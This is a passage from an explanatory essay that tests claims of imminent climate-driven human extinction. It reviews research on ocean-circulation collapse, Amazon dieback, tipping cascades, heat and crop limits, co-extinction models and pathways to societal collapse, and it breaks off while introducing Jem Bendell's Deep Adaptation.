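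René van Westen and colleagues slowly added fresh water to the North Atlantic in a detailed climate model until the ocean's circulation collapsed. They found that the amount of fresh water the circulation carries across the southern end of the Atlantic gives advance warning of a collapse. Measurements suggest that the real ocean is moving towards one, but their 2024 paper gave no date. A later preprint from the same group put the chance of a collapse before 2050 at 59%, give or take 17 percentage points.

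Two studies published in early 2025 were more reassuring. Jens Terhaar and colleagues estimated the strength of the Atlantic overturning circulation from heat exchanged between the ocean and the air, and found no decline since the 1960s. Jonathan Baker and colleagues examined 34 climate models under extreme increases in carbon dioxide or fresh water. The circulation weakened but never stopped completely, because winds around Antarctica kept pulling deep water to the surface.

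Later that year, Sybren Drijfhout and colleagues examined simulations that run beyond 2100. The circulation shut down in 70% of the simulations with high emissions, 37% of those with intermediate emissions and 25% of those with low emissions. In the simulations where it shut down, water in the far north stopped mixing deeply enough to drive the circulation around the middle of this century, and the shutdown followed after 2100.

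Some of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. The Ditlevsens dated the start of a collapse, while Drijfhout and colleagues looked for its end. Baker and colleagues counted a weak current as having survived, even though a current that weak could still cause terrible damage. But much of the disagreement is real, and it remained in June 2026, when the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board published a brief on tipping points. The brief lists the weakening or collapse of the ocean's deep-water circulation among the growing risks, but United Nations University's *Earth System Tipping Points* notes that scientists are not equally certain about every system or how soon it might change.

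The best estimate is that a collapse takes 50 years, and the shortest estimate is 15, so a collapse that began today would end in 2041 at the earliest. People would feel it sooner, since even a partial collapse would change the weather. Parts of the North Atlantic region would become 4 to 10°C colder, and the monsoons that water crops in Africa and Asia would weaken.

A collapse of the Atlantic circulation would cool the world as a whole by about half a degree, because less heat would reach the north. Farmers in places such as Ireland and Mali would still suffer, but the collapse would not add to the many degrees of warming that the extinction argument requires.

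One part of this system, the sinking of surface water in the Labrador and Irminger Seas near Greenland, could change much faster. It can stop while the rest of the circulation continues. Armstrong McKay and colleagues estimate a threshold of 1.8°C of warming and a transition time of about 10 years, or as little as 5. The low end of their threshold range is 1.1°C, so the shutdown could conceivably begin and end within the next several years. It would cool the region by 2 to 3°C and might cool the world by up to half a degree. European summers and winters could become more erratic, but the shutdown would not threaten the lives of people in most of the world.

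### How much heat could the Amazon add?

Trees in the Amazon rainforest draw water from the soil and release it into the air, and this recycled water provides on average about a third of the basin's rain. Where drought or clearing removes enough trees, less rain falls on the forest downwind. Grass spreads into the gaps and burns more easily than rainforest, so fires kill more trees. About 40% of the forest is thought to grow where the present climate could sustain either forest or open, savanna-like land.

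Deforestation greatly lowers the threshold for Amazon dieback. Armstrong McKay and colleagues cite modelling, then still under review, in which regional dieback begins at 3.7 to 4°C of warming if no more forest is cleared. Clearing 22 to 28% of the forest lowers this to 1.5 to 1.9°C. About 17% had already been cleared by 2022. Dieback could therefore begin within a couple of decades, depending on both the global temperature and what landowners and governments in South America do.

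Models differ even on where dieback would happen. When researchers ran 12 climate models to 2300, parts of the forest died back in nine of them, at global warming levels from 1.5 to 10.2°C. Another study used a model detailed enough to simulate individual storms and found that clearing trees reduced rainfall less than expected, though the study covered only a short period.

A partial dieback would release about 30 gigatonnes of carbon, or roughly three years of emissions from fossil fuels. Using the IPCC's figure of 1.65°C per 1,000 gigatonnes:

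$$30 \times \frac{1.65}{1000} \approx 0.05\,^{\circ}\mathrm{C}$$

Armstrong McKay and colleagues estimate 0.1°C because bare land also affects the climate in other ways, such as by evaporating less water. By the same calculation, even if every tree burned, the 150 to 200 gigatonnes of carbon in the forest would add only about 0.25 to 0.33°C. The people who live there would feel the change long before it was complete. Two years of severe drought from 2023 have already brought water shortages and more fires.

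### Can one collapse set off the others?

A cascade happens when one element tips and pushes another past its threshold. *The risk of a hothouse Earth trajectory*, by Ripple, Wolf and colleagues, describes a cascade in which meltwater from Greenland weakens the Atlantic circulation, the tropical rain belt moves south, part of the Amazon dries out, and the carbon from its dead trees warms the world further.

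The standard test of this idea uses a very simple model. Nico Wunderling and colleagues published one in 2021 for Greenland, West Antarctica, the Atlantic circulation and the Amazon. Each element has a number *x*, which is about −1 when the element is intact and rises above 1 when it has tipped. It changes as follows:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \frac{1}{\tau}\left(-x^3 + x + 0.385\,\frac{\Delta T}{T_c} + p\right)$$

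Δ*T* is the global warming, *T*<sub>c</sub> is the element's threshold, *p* is the push from the other elements, and *τ* sets how slowly the element responds. With no push, the intact state disappears when the warming reaches the threshold, and *x* then climbs until the element has tipped. With a push of 0.1, the intact state disappears at 74% of the usual threshold, so an element that would have tipped at 4°C would tip at about 3°C.

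A tipped element can push another across its threshold decades earlier, but it doesn't make a slow element change quickly. An ice sheet's transition time, *τ*, is still very long, however many of its neighbours have tipped. A cascade that begins with Greenland also can't spread until Greenland has produced enough meltwater.

Wunderling and colleagues ran the model about three million times because nobody knows the right thresholds or the strength of the connections. At up to 2°C of warming, about a third of the runs contained a cascade. Cascades usually began with an ice sheet, and the Atlantic circulation passed them on. The researchers let each run continue until it settled, so the results cover thousands of years. They took the strength of each connection from a survey of experts published in 2009, which is much weaker evidence than a measurement.

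Eos' *Earth's Climate May Go from Greenhouse to Hothouse* mentions a newer study of the same four elements. It estimated a 45% chance that at least one of them tips by 2300 under current policies, even if warming passes 1.5°C and later falls back below it.

The 2025 report examined 20 connections and found most, but not all, to be destabilising. For example, a collapse of the Atlantic circulation would cool Greenland and might bring more rain to the southern Amazon, though it could also dry out the northern Amazon, as in Ripple and colleagues' example. Abrams and colleagues acknowledge that there is little direct evidence of cascades so far, and that scientists know even less about how cascades would spread from nature into society.

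### The hothouse Earth papers

A 2018 paper by Will Steffen and colleagues made famous the idea that cascades could carry the whole planet to a much hotter state. They suggested that there might be a threshold at around 2°C of warming. Beyond it, feedbacks would keep heating the Earth even after people cut their emissions, until it was perhaps 4 to 5°C warmer than in pre-industrial times, with seas 10 to 60 metres higher.

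They did not expect this to happen quickly. In their table, permafrost, weaker carbon sinks and dying forests add about half a degree by 2100 on top of 2°C of warming. The rest would take centuries or millennia. Richard Betts of the UK's Met Office pointed out soon afterwards that the paper was an essay based on earlier research, with no new model, and that the 2°C threshold was speculative.

Ripple and colleagues, several of whom had worked with Steffen, returned to the subject in *One Earth* in February 2026. Most news reports missed their distinction between a hothouse *trajectory* and a hothouse *state*. On a hothouse trajectory, feedbacks have committed the planet to much higher temperatures in the long run. The hothouse state is the far-off result, with extreme heat and seas many metres higher.

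Their case rests more on uncertainty than on a forecast. They say that the world warmed faster than many scientists expected, that ten of the sixteen tipping elements they list could add to the warming, and that nobody knows exactly where the thresholds are or how quickly a cascade would unfold. They write that "Science doesn't have a precise answer" about whether the Earth is now at risk of entering a hothouse trajectory.

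Their argument is stronger over thousands of years than over decades. They cite an estimate that doubling carbon dioxide could eventually warm the world by about 8°C once ice sheets and vegetation have fully adjusted. Carbon dioxide is now at 153% of its 1750 level, which is 0.61 of a doubling:

$$0.61 \times 8 \approx 4.9\,^{\circ}\mathrm{C}$$

That would be a hothouse by their definition, even with no further emissions. But 8°C is a high estimate, and carbon dioxide would have to stay at today's level for thousands of years instead of falling once emissions stopped. The median projection for 2300 is lower, at 3.3°C, with a range of 2.3 to 4.6°C, under intermediate emissions, which they think present policies may resemble. Those projections may leave out some of the feedbacks that worry them.

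Swinda Falkena, a climate scientist at Utrecht University who worked on neither paper, told Eos that the likelihood of a hothouse trajectory is low. She still thinks the world should be concerned because such a severe outcome is plausible. This seems a fair judgement of the 2026 paper too, since Ripple and colleagues show that a hothouse trajectory can't be ruled out, but not that it is likely.

In *Uninhabitable Earth Draws Near*, McPherson said that the paper by Ripple and colleagues wasn't open-access. He quoted only its abstract, along with articles from *Futurism* and *The Guardian*. The word "uninhabitable" came from the *Futurism* headline. Ripple and colleagues describe a hotter planet with much higher seas, but they never predict that it would be uninhabitable.

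The paper distinguishes between a trajectory and a state after the abstract, and McPherson doesn't mention the distinction. He treats a warning that people might soon make great warming unavoidable as a warning that the warming itself is near. He offers no calculation or study to support his view that a hothouse is much closer than the paper indicates. His one example of how near a catastrophe is comes from Nepal, where he says a melting glacier led to thousands of deaths. Such a disaster shows how dangerous a melting glacier can be for the people below it, but it can't show how close the Greenland ice sheet or the Amazon is to a threshold.

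McPherson also leaves out the paper's main practical point. Ripple and colleagues think avoiding a hothouse trajectory is "far more achievable" than reversing one, and they call for the rapid emissions cuts that he considers futile.

### Is "tipping point" a useful idea?

Some climate scientists object to the tipping-point framework itself. Robert Kopp and colleagues argued in *Nature Climate Change* in 2024 that people use "tipping point" for too many different things, and that it can confuse the public and distract from more certain dangers. Heatwaves, for example, kill people whether or not a tipping point is crossed.

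The complaint about loose language is partly right. In ordinary speech, a tipping point suggests sudden change. Some researchers restrict the term to abrupt changes, which excludes the slow loss of an ice sheet, and others require the change to be irreversible. The IPCC's main definition includes the phrase "often abruptly and/or irreversibly", so the change doesn't have to be abrupt or irreversible. Armstrong McKay and colleagues count changes that take up to about 10,000 years, ten times the limit in the original 2008 list. By that definition, someone can truthfully say that the world is about to pass a tipping point even if nothing dramatic happens for centuries.

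They reply that a tipping point need not be fast. Under their definition, the change must start to sustain itself beyond a certain amount of warming and then have large effects. This rules out many feedbacks that people often call tipping points, including the loss of Arctic summer sea ice. They also excluded seabed methane hydrates, because scattered local releases would add up roughly in proportion to the warming.

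The other main objection is that the evidence from models is limited. Several thresholds are based on only a few simulations, and the lists of tipping elements keep changing. In 2022 Arctic winter sea ice was listed as a core tipping element. The 2023 report classed it as probably not a tipping element, and the 2025 report classes it as uncertain. The latest climate models show many abrupt shifts, but often at different temperatures in different models, and an abrupt shift doesn't necessarily sustain itself.

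Defenders of the framework accept much of this but answer that the models leave out important processes, so they may miss real tipping points. The Atlantic circulation and the ice sheets have changed greatly in the past, sometimes after only modest warming. Scientists are now running the same tests in many models to find out which thresholds are robust. The Potsdam Institute announced this project in *Risk of passing multiple climate tipping points escalates above 1.5°C global warming* (2022).

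They also argue that waiting for certainty would be reckless. Abrams and colleagues point out that European insurers must hold enough money to survive a loss with only a 0.5% chance of happening in any year, and that engineers design nuclear plants for hazards expected once in 10,000 years. Preventing a collapse of the Atlantic circulation would be worth a great deal of money and effort even if the chance of one were only a few percent. That argument for caution doesn't depend on a collapse being likely or happening by 2030.

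## Could warming kill every human, or most complex life?

If the world warmed by many degrees within a few years, heat, hunger and the loss of other species could each kill on an enormous scale. With 10°C of warming, they might together kill most people. But some high mountains and land near the poles would probably stay habitable, and the studies that McPherson relies on don't predict human extinction.

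### When the body can't cool itself

A resting person produces about 100 watts of heat, which has to leave through the skin. In air hotter than the skin, evaporating sweat is the only way to lose that heat. Wet-bulb temperature, the reading of a ventilated thermometer wrapped in wet cloth, measures how far evaporation can cool something. It equals the air temperature at 100% humidity and is lower in drier air.

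*An adaptability limit to climate change due to heat stress* (Sherwood and Huber, 2010) argued that nobody could survive for long at a wet-bulb temperature above 35°C, roughly the temperature of skin, even if they were naked, soaked with water and resting in the shade in a gale. In their data for 1999–2008, the wet-bulb temperature never passed 31°C, and the most common yearly peak was 26 to 27°C.

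Their climate model raised these peaks by about 0.75°C per degree of global warming, because the tropics warm more slowly than the rest of the world. About 7°C of warming would take a few small zones past the limit, and 11 to 12°C would do the same to the places where most people now live. These figures start from the years around 2003, when the world was already some 0.85°C warmer than in 1850–1900. From the earlier baseline, the same rule gives these yearly peaks:

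| Warming above 1850–1900 | Most common wet-bulb peak | Wet-bulb peak in the worst places |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85°C (1999–2008) | 26–27°C | 30°C |
| 3°C | 28°C | 32°C |
| 5°C | 30°C | 33°C |
| 10°C | 33°C | 37°C |

Heat becomes dangerous well below a wet-bulb temperature of 35°C. *Greatly enhanced risk to humans* (Vecellio, Kong and colleagues, 2023) relied on experiments with healthy young adults doing very light activity in the heat. In humid air, their body temperature began to climb without levelling off at a wet-bulb temperature of about 30.6°C, and in hot, dry air this happened at lower wet-bulb temperatures. Crossing this limit doesn't kill people outright, but they need relief within hours, according to Penn State.

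Other published limits range from about 21°C to more than 37°C, partly because researchers define them differently. Xu, Rioux and colleagues (2024), in *Validation of livability environmental limits to heat and humidity*, calculated the conditions in which body temperature would reach about 38°C within six hours. These correspond to a wet-bulb temperature of 33°C in very humid air but only 21°C in desert air at 50°C, which heats the body faster than sweat can cool it. For survival, *A physiological approach for assessing human survivability and liveability to heat* gives limits of 25.8 to 34.1°C for young adults and 21.9 to 33.7°C for older ones. In *HomoTherm*, a 2026 comparison, three of four models had survival limits above 37°C. HomoTherm's own model lets the skin warm up, which helps the body shed heat in more humid air. Chamber tests can't determine the survival limit because researchers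 have to stop them long before anyone is in danger.

Heat also kills many people at temperatures that healthy adults can tolerate. *The existential risk space of climate change* notes deaths at wet-bulb temperatures below 28°C in the European heatwave of 2003, which killed about 70,000 people, most of them old. The survival limit for a resting adult is therefore a poor guide to how many people a heatwave will kill, but it matters for extinction, which requires that the healthiest people die too.

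### Who would survive the heat?

Vecellio and colleagues calculate that at 1.5°C of warming, close to the present level, Lahore, a Pakistani city of more than 13 million people, would spend about 70 hours a year beyond the laboratory limit. The figure rises to 447 hours at 3°C and 1,014 at 4°C. At 4°C, the Yemeni port of Al Hudaydah would spend 2,407 hours beyond the limit, more than a quarter of the year, while New York would spend 23.

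At 4°C of warming, about 2.7 billion people would face heat beyond the limit for the equivalent of at least a week of eight-hour days each year. Outdoor work would become deadly for part of the year in some of the world's poorest and most crowded regions. Air conditioning would help people who had it, but Sherwood and Huber doubted that billions of people could afford it, and a power cut during a heatwave could kill a large part of a city's population.

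At 5°C of warming, small areas could become too hot for anyone without artificial cooling. Later models lowered the estimate of the warming this would take. According to *Observational and model evidence together support wide-spread exposure to noncompensable heat*, they reached a wet-bulb temperature of 35°C in some years around the Persian Gulf and in South Asia after 3 to 4°C of warming. In Science Feedback's *Scientists explain what New York Magazine article on “The Uninhabitable Earth” gets wrong* (2017), Chris Colose expected patches of the tropics to become uninhabitable beyond 4 to 5°C. Another reviewer, Daniel Swain, saw no plausible climate scenario in which the whole Earth became uninhabitable. David Archer was more sympathetic to the magazine article and thought its overall thrust was not wrong.

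Sherwood and Huber expected warming of 10°C to make nearly half of today's habitable land uninhabitable. In their simulation, humid heat reached higher levels even in Siberia than it does anywhere in the tropics now. If the laboratory limit is the better guide, most land outside the polar regions would exceed it at some point every year.

Survivors would need somewhere cool, and such places would still exist. In Costa Rica, it is about 15°C cooler at 3,000 metres than at sea level (Colwell, 2020, *Why spatial scale matters in predicting synchrony of ecological disruption*). El Alto in Bolivia, a city of almost 900,000 people at about 4,000 metres, averages roughly 8°C. Ushuaia, at the southern tip of Argentina, averages about 10°C in January, its warmest month. If it warmed by 10°C, January there would be about as warm as July in Paris is now.

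### Could every harvest fail?

In 2017 Chuang Zhao and colleagues combined several kinds of crop studies and found that each degree of global warming lowers average yields by 7.4% for maize, 6% for wheat and 3.2% for rice. They assumed that farmers don't adapt and left out the benefit plants get from extra carbon dioxide. At 3°C of warming, about 1.5°C more than now, maize yields would be 11% lower than today, wheat 9% and rice 5%. At 5°C the losses would be 26%, 21% and 11%. The losses could well be larger, because maize yields drop steeply once days become hotter than about 30°C, and one bad year can be much worse than the average.

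Crop losses of that size could starve a great many people, especially in poor countries that import their grain. Richer countries could still feed themselves, partly by giving less grain to animals. The same linear estimate shouldn't be extended to 10°C of warming, because farming might then fail across most of the tropics and subtropics. Farming could move towards the poles, but much of northern Canada has thin soil over rock, so the new fields wouldn't replace the old ones.

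Even then, the loss would have to be nearly total to kill everyone. The world grows about 3 billion tonnes of cereals a year, and each tonne holds enough energy to feed four people for a year. If people ate everything that was left, a 90% loss would leave enough for about 1.2 billion people, and a 99% loss enough for 120 million. Real famines are much deadlier than this arithmetic implies, because the food doesn't reach everyone and people fight over it. But for humans to go extinct, hunger would also have to kill potato farmers in the Andes, fishing communities in Iceland and herders in Mongolia.

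### Is 3°C a lethal limit?

McPherson has said he can see no habitat for humans at 3.5 to 4°C of warming, and his later argument from the Pliocene uses an even lower figure. *Homo sapiens* has never lived on a planet that much warmer than in pre-industrial times, which is a good reason to worry but doesn't prove that humans can't live on one.

The global average temperature is about 15°C, but local averages vary widely. Yakutsk in Siberia averages about −9°C over the year, while some towns on the southern edge of the Sahara average close to 30°C. Marino (2026) argues in *Homeothermy, microclimate and heat tolerance* that a global average is a poor measure of how heat affects the body. Survival depends on local humidity, sun, wind and water, and on how hard a person is working.

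Places with an average yearly temperature above 29°C cover 0.8% of the world's land, mostly in the Sahara. In 2020, Chi Xu and colleagues estimated that under very high emissions, such places would cover nearly a fifth of the land by 2070. A third of humanity lives in the areas that would be affected. Many of those people would suffer terribly if they stayed, and if they moved, it would be the largest migration in history. About four fifths of the world's land would still average below 29°C.

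McPherson's main source for the Pliocene is Burke, Williams and colleagues (2018), in *Pliocene and Eocene provide best analogs for near-future climates*. They used three climate models to describe each place on land by its summer and winter temperature and rainfall. Then they searched six earlier periods for the closest match. The mid-Pliocene, about three million years ago, becomes the most common match by 2030 with very high emissions and by 2040 with moderate emissions.

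The Pliocene can be the most common match among the six periods before the global average temperature reaches its Pliocene level. McPherson says the Pliocene was at least 2°C warmer than today, but Burke and colleagues put it at 1.8 to 3.6°C above the pre-industrial level. The lower figure is only about 0.4°C above present long-term warming.

Lucy, the early human relative whose skeleton was found in Ethiopia, lived during the Pliocene. Burke and colleagues write that every species alive today has an ancestor that survived both the Pliocene and the much hotter Eocene, around 50 million years ago. They are still worried, because the climate is now changing much faster and farms and cities stand in the way of species that need to move. They don't estimate how many species will die out, and McPherson added the claim about human extinction himself.

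### Species beyond their known limits

In the second paper, *The projected timing of abrupt ecological disruption from climate change* (*Nature*, April 2020), Trisos, Merow and Pigot divided the world into squares 100 kilometres across and mapped the ranges of more than 30,000 species. They counted a species as exposed in a square once the temperature there had stayed for at least five years above the highest the species had experienced anywhere in its range.

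Exposure tends to come suddenly because species that live together often have similar limits. Of the species in a square that become exposed this century, an average of 73% do so at about the same time. With very high emissions, these abrupt events begin in tropical oceans before 2030 and in tropical forests by 2050. McPherson summarises this as the collapse of ocean ecosystems in the 2020s.

Christopher Trisos was more careful in University of Maryland's *Climate-Driven Species Loss Coming Sooner than Expected*, saying that researchers would expect extinctions after exposure, "but not necessarily", because they have no evidence either way about whether the species could persist. In the study, an event is abrupt if more than a fifth of the species in a square become exposed within a decade. This happens in fewer than 2% of squares if warming stays below 2°C and in 15% at 4°C. Species in the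 other 85% may still become exposed more gradually.

Colwell thinks even these results exaggerate how sudden the losses will be. One of the squares covers Costa Rican mangroves, rainforest, cloud forest and treeless summits, but the study uses a single temperature for the whole square. An animal there might survive by moving uphill. Some species may also tolerate more heat than they experience in their present range.

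If the same test were applied to humans, only places hotter than anywhere people now live would count as exposed. *Climate change could cause abrupt biodiversity losses this century*, published in The Conversation, describes the danger to people as a loss of food and income. Hundreds of millions of people in the regions at risk eat wild-caught fish, and many of them are poor. This harm falls far short of human extinction, which would also require the deaths of people who live far from the sea.

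### The co-extinction model

McPherson's strongest-sounding source is *Co-extinctions annihilate planetary life during extreme environmental change* (2018), by Giovanni Strona and Corey Bradshaw. Co-extinction is the loss of a species because something it depends on has died out, as when a plant disappears and the insects that eat it starve. Strona and Bradshaw built 2,000 virtual Earths, stocked them with invented land species linked in food webs, and heated or cooled them by about 50°C in small steps. In these simulations, including co-extinctions made the loss of diversity up to ten times worse, and most life collapsed after about 5°C of change in either direction.

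In Flinders University's *Losing species risks domino extinction* (2018), Strona said that 5 to 6°C of warming "is enough to wipe out most life on the planet". The model behind this claim is much weaker evidence than the quote suggests. The researchers found no data on the highest temperatures plants can survive, so they used temperatures from the hottest places where people had recorded each plant. This gave plants a median limit of 23.7°C, compared with 35°C for animals. In the model, warming therefore kills many plants early, and the animals starve. But drought, competitors or a mountain range, rather than heat, may keep a real plant out of hotter places, and gardeners often grow plants well outside their natural range.

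The cooling half of the experiment can be compared with the past. The coldest part of the last ice age was about 7°C colder than the pre-industrial climate. According to the model, that should have been enough to destroy most life, yet most of today's species survived it. That cooling was slow, but the cooling after the asteroid impact 66 million years ago was fast. Strona and Bradshaw cite an estimate that the surface cooled by 16°C within three years, about three times what their virtual Earths could survive. They say some species survived because some places cooled less than others, whereas the model changes the temperature almost evenly. Real warming would also be uneven.

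McPherson cites Strona and Bradshaw's paper as evidence that the present rate of change will probably kill all life. Strona and Bradshaw did not choose a particular time scale for their model, so it can't show what any given rate of change will do. They also say the collapse they describe would not necessarily leave the Earth completely lifeless.

Strona and Bradshaw published a more realistic model four years later in *Coextinctions dominate future vertebrate losses from climate and land use change* (2022), where they call the first one a proof of concept with many simplifications. The new model simulates communities of land vertebrates up to 2100, and the average community loses 13 to 27% of its diversity, depending on emissions. The worst case involves more than 4°C of warming, close to the point of collapse in the old model. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because the new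 model assumes that animals never run out of plants and insects to eat, which may be too optimistic.

In the new model, large animals high in the food web are the most threatened. Humans are large, reproduce slowly and eat other animals, so McPherson has a point that our species is vulnerable. But people breed crops, water them and carry them to new places, which no animal in either model can do. Wheat, rice and maize don't need insects to pollinate them. Losing all pollinators would reduce the world's crop production by roughly 5 to 8% and make diets much poorer, since many fruits, nuts and vegetables depend on them.

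### What earlier warmings did

The end-Permian extinction, 252 million years ago, is the closest that complex life has come to disappearing. The warming 56 million years ago was similar in size by some estimates, but far less deadly. Geologists' estimates for both are approximate:

| | End-Permian | 56 million years ago | Present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warming | 6–10°C | 5–6°C | 1.4–1.5°C so far |
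| Time it took | 10,000–100,000 years | 3,000–20,000 years | mostly since 1970 |
| Fastest average rate per decade | 0.01°C | 0.02°C | 0.27°C |
| Losses | 80–95% of marine species, most land vertebrates | 30–50% of one group of tiny seafloor species, no mass extinction | about 1% of vertebrates since 1500, mostly from other causes |

Volcanic gases, acid water and a loss of oxygen in the sea also killed species at the end of the Permian, so temperature alone doesn't explain how many species died out. Even so, some land animals survived, including a burrowing plant-eater about the size of a pig and the ancestors of mammals. During the later warming, mammals spread across the northern continents, and many became smaller. Sherwood and Huber calculate that mammals could have survived in most places even when the world was about 10°C warmer than now, although those mammals had far longer to adapt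 than mammals would now.

The present warming is more than ten times as fast as either event by these averages, though the rock record may not show short bursts of rapid change, so the real gap may be smaller. McPherson argues that this speed will kill us, and it is the main problem for many species. A forest can't move hundreds of kilometres in a century, and a tree that takes decades to produce seed can't evolve quickly. But people can switch crops in a season and move in a week, if they have the money and are allowed across borders.

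Rapid temperature change is also harmless unless the change is large. In many places the temperature changes by 10°C between morning and afternoon. During the last ice age, Greenland repeatedly warmed by around 10°C within decades, and the climate of the North Atlantic region changed with it. Burke and colleagues describe these episodes as the only well-established past changes comparable in speed to those expected this century. Small groups of hunters in Europe lived through many of them. However, they had no farms or cities to lose, and the world as a whole changed much less than Greenland did.

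Two studies have tried to estimate how much warming causes a mass extinction. Haijun Song and colleagues compared temperature with marine fossils over 450 million years and in 2021 put the threshold at 5.2°C of warming at a rate of more than 10°C per million years. The world is already warming thousands of times faster than that, but it hasn't warmed by 5.2°C. The warming 56 million years ago came close to both thresholds or passed them without causing a mass extinction, so 5.2°C is probably too low to be a firm threshold. Kunio Kaiho's 2022 estimate is about 9°C for sea animals and 7°C for land vertebrates, and he doesn't expect 9°C before the year 2500 even with very high emissions.

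Warming well below such a threshold could still cause severe losses. Mark Urban combined 485 studies in 2024 and found that the highest emissions would threaten about a third of species with extinction. Justin Penn and Curtis Deutsch calculated in 2022 that continued high emissions could lead to a mass extinction in the oceans by about 2300.

The ecologist Gerardo Ceballos, whom McPherson quotes, told the BBC in 2015 that if the present extinction continues, "our species itself would likely disappear early on". He was giving an opinion about a mass extinction that might take centuries or longer. His study measured how fast vertebrates are disappearing and did not estimate how long humans will last.

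### Would abandoned nuclear plants finish the job?

McPherson's final fallback is the claim that radiation from abandoned nuclear plants would destroy the ozone layer and superheat the planet. His reference for the superheating is *Finch*, a 2021 science-fiction film in which a solar flare destroys the ozone layer.

The accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima give a better idea of the danger. Chernobyl released about 14 billion billion becquerels of radioactivity (one becquerel is one atomic decay per second), and radiation sickness killed 28 plant workers and firefighters within months. Three reactors melted down at Fukushima in 2011, but they released about a tenth as much iodine and a fifth as much caesium as Chernobyl, and nobody died of radiation sickness.

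Suppose that all of the roughly 440 power reactors in the world released as much as Chernobyl. A UN scientific committee estimated in 1988 that the accident would eventually give the world's population a combined dose of 600,000 sieverts, the unit for the harm that radiation does to the body. Shared among 8.2 billion people, the average lifetime dose from 440 such accidents would be:

$$\frac{440 \times 600{,}000}{8.2 \text{ billion}} \approx 0.03 \text{ sieverts}$$

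That is about 13 years of natural background radiation. At the usual estimate of a 5% risk of fatal cancer per sievert, that dose would cause about 13 million cancer deaths. Without treatment, a sudden dose of 4 or 5 sieverts kills about half of the people who receive it, so some people close to the plants would die quickly.

The toll could be much higher. Pools of used fuel often hold more long-lived radioactivity than the reactor beside them, and after a collapse nobody would evacuate towns or test milk for contamination. If the doses were ten times as large, the average person would receive 0.3 sieverts, about twice the lifetime dose from natural sources, and more than 100 million people might die of cancer. People in Patagonia and New Zealand, far from most reactors, would receive less than the average.

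Most of the radioactive material from a burning reactor stays well below the ozone layer and falls or washes out. Even if all of it reached the ozone layer, there would be too little. Each decay releases at most about a million electronvolts in this rough calculation, or 1.6 × 10⁻¹³ joules:

$$440 \times 1.4 \times 10^{19} \times 1.6 \times 10^{-13} \approx 1 \text{ billion watts}$$

Cosmic rays constantly bring a few billion watts into the atmosphere, much of it at the height of the ozone layer, without destroying the layer. The radiation from the reactors would also fade quickly, because most of the gases they released would decay within weeks. Losing the ozone layer would be dangerous because more ultraviolet light would reach people and crops, but it wouldn't superheat the planet. Ozone is a greenhouse gas, and its loss from the upper atmosphere since the 1970s has, if anything, slightly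 cooled the surface.

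## Could climate change end civilisation within decades?

Civilisation could collapse without everyone dying, so the evidence against near-term extinction doesn't show that civilisation is safe. The early steps towards a collapse, such as failed harvests and soaring food prices, have happened before, and warming makes them more likely. There is much less evidence for the later steps, in which states fail across the world and don't recover. No one has shown that such a collapse is likely by 2050, but it can't be ruled out.

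### From failed harvests to failed states

Most accounts of a climate-driven collapse begin with drought and heat ruining harvests in several food-exporting countries in the same year. Governments ban exports to protect their own people, prices soar, and families in importing countries go hungry. Some people leave, others riot or fight, and weak governments fall. Trade and finance then spread the damage to countries that had enough food.

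The best evidence is for simultaneous harvest failures. Four countries supply about 87% of the world's maize exports. Michelle Tigchelaar and colleagues calculated in 2018 that the chance of all four losing more than 10% of their crop in the same year was close to zero, but would rise to 7% with 2°C of warming and 86% with 4°C. At 7% a year, the odds of at least one such failure in a decade are roughly even. The calculation doesn't account for farmers changing what they grow and where, which could lower the risk.

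The world could probably cope with one such year. Grain stocks equal about 30% of yearly use, and animals eat more than a third of all cereals. But more than half the stocks are in China, which might not sell them, and a second or third bad harvest in a row would be much more dangerous. An even larger shock is possible. *Planetary Solvency* (Trust, Saye and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which a collapse of the Atlantic circulation, combined with 2.5°C of warming, roughly halves the land suitable for growing wheat and maize.

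Small losses of food cause large price rises, because people cut other spending before they eat less. Michael Roberts and Wolfram Schlenker estimated in 2013 that American biofuel rules, which take about 5% of the calories in staple crops off the food market, raise prices by 20 to 30%. Panic can add much more, as in 2007–08, when the price of rice roughly tripled within months despite a good world harvest. Will Martin and Kym Anderson attributed about 45% of the rise in rice prices between 2006 and 2008 to export bans and similar policies. Food riots broke out in dozens of countries and Haiti's prime minister lost office, but no state collapsed.

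Hunger and heat also make people move. The World Bank estimated in 2021 that climate change could drive up to 216 million people to other parts of their own countries by 2050. The Australian climate analyst David Spratt (2026), in *Could Four Billion People Die at 3°C?*, cites a study in which 3°C of warming gives well over a billion people an extra incentive to emigrate. Many of them might not leave, since the poorest people often can't afford to. Altiorem's *Recalibrating climate risk* puts the number of people displaced by disasters in the decade to 2025 at 250 million. Most such moves are short and within one country.

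The link between climate change and war is weaker still. In 2019 a panel of 11 experts convened by Katharine Mach and colleagues estimated that climate had influenced between 3% and 20% of armed conflict within countries over the past century. They gave a 13% chance that 2°C of warming would substantially increase the risk of conflict, and a 26% chance for 4°C. They judged that poverty and weak government mattered more.

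Syria is the most disputed case. A severe drought began there in 2006, farming families moved to the cities, and civil war followed in 2011. Some researchers consider the drought a contributing cause of the war. Jan Selby and colleagues argued in 2017 that the drought had displaced far fewer people than the often-quoted 1.5 million, and found little evidence that these migrants had started the protests. The war drove about half of all Syrians from their homes. More than a million went to Lebanon, a country of about five million people, and the Lebanese state survived their arrival.

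Financial losses can spread around the world within weeks. World trade volume fell by about 12% in 2009, but world output fell by less than 2% and grew again the next year. The pandemic cut output by about 3% in 2020, also briefly. A climate shock could be larger. In *Parasol Lost*, Trust, Bettis and colleagues (2026) cite a "plausible but severe" scenario in which the world economy shrinks by 15 to 20% over five years, similar to the Great Depression, when world output fell by about 15% in three years. The Depression brought down governments and helped Hitler to power, but Spratt points out that American death rates did not rise even though national output fell by 30%.

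The argument is weakest at the step from the failure of several states to the lasting collapse of nearly all of them. Somalia had no working central government for most of the 1990s and 2000s. Many people died or fled, but neighbouring states kept functioning, and Somali traders built a telephone network. State failure would become worldwide only if shocks came faster than societies could repair the damage and also hit the countries that would normally send help. Each decade of warming makes this more plausible, because disasters become more severe and more frequent.

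Civilisation's most dangerous dependence may be on fertiliser. About half of humanity depends on food grown with nitrogen fertiliser, which factories make mainly from natural gas. If war or a financial breakdown stopped the fertiliser trade for several seasons, harvests would fall even where the weather was good.

### Bendell and the claim that collapse is inevitable

Jem Bendell, a professor of sustainability leadership at the University of Cumbria, self-published *Deep Adaptation* in 2018 after a journal's reviewers asked for major changes. He concluded that climate change had made the collapse of society inevitable in the near term, and urged readers to prepare for it emotionally and practically. The paper had more than 450,000 downloads by mid-2020 and strongly influenced the protest movement Extinction Rebellion.

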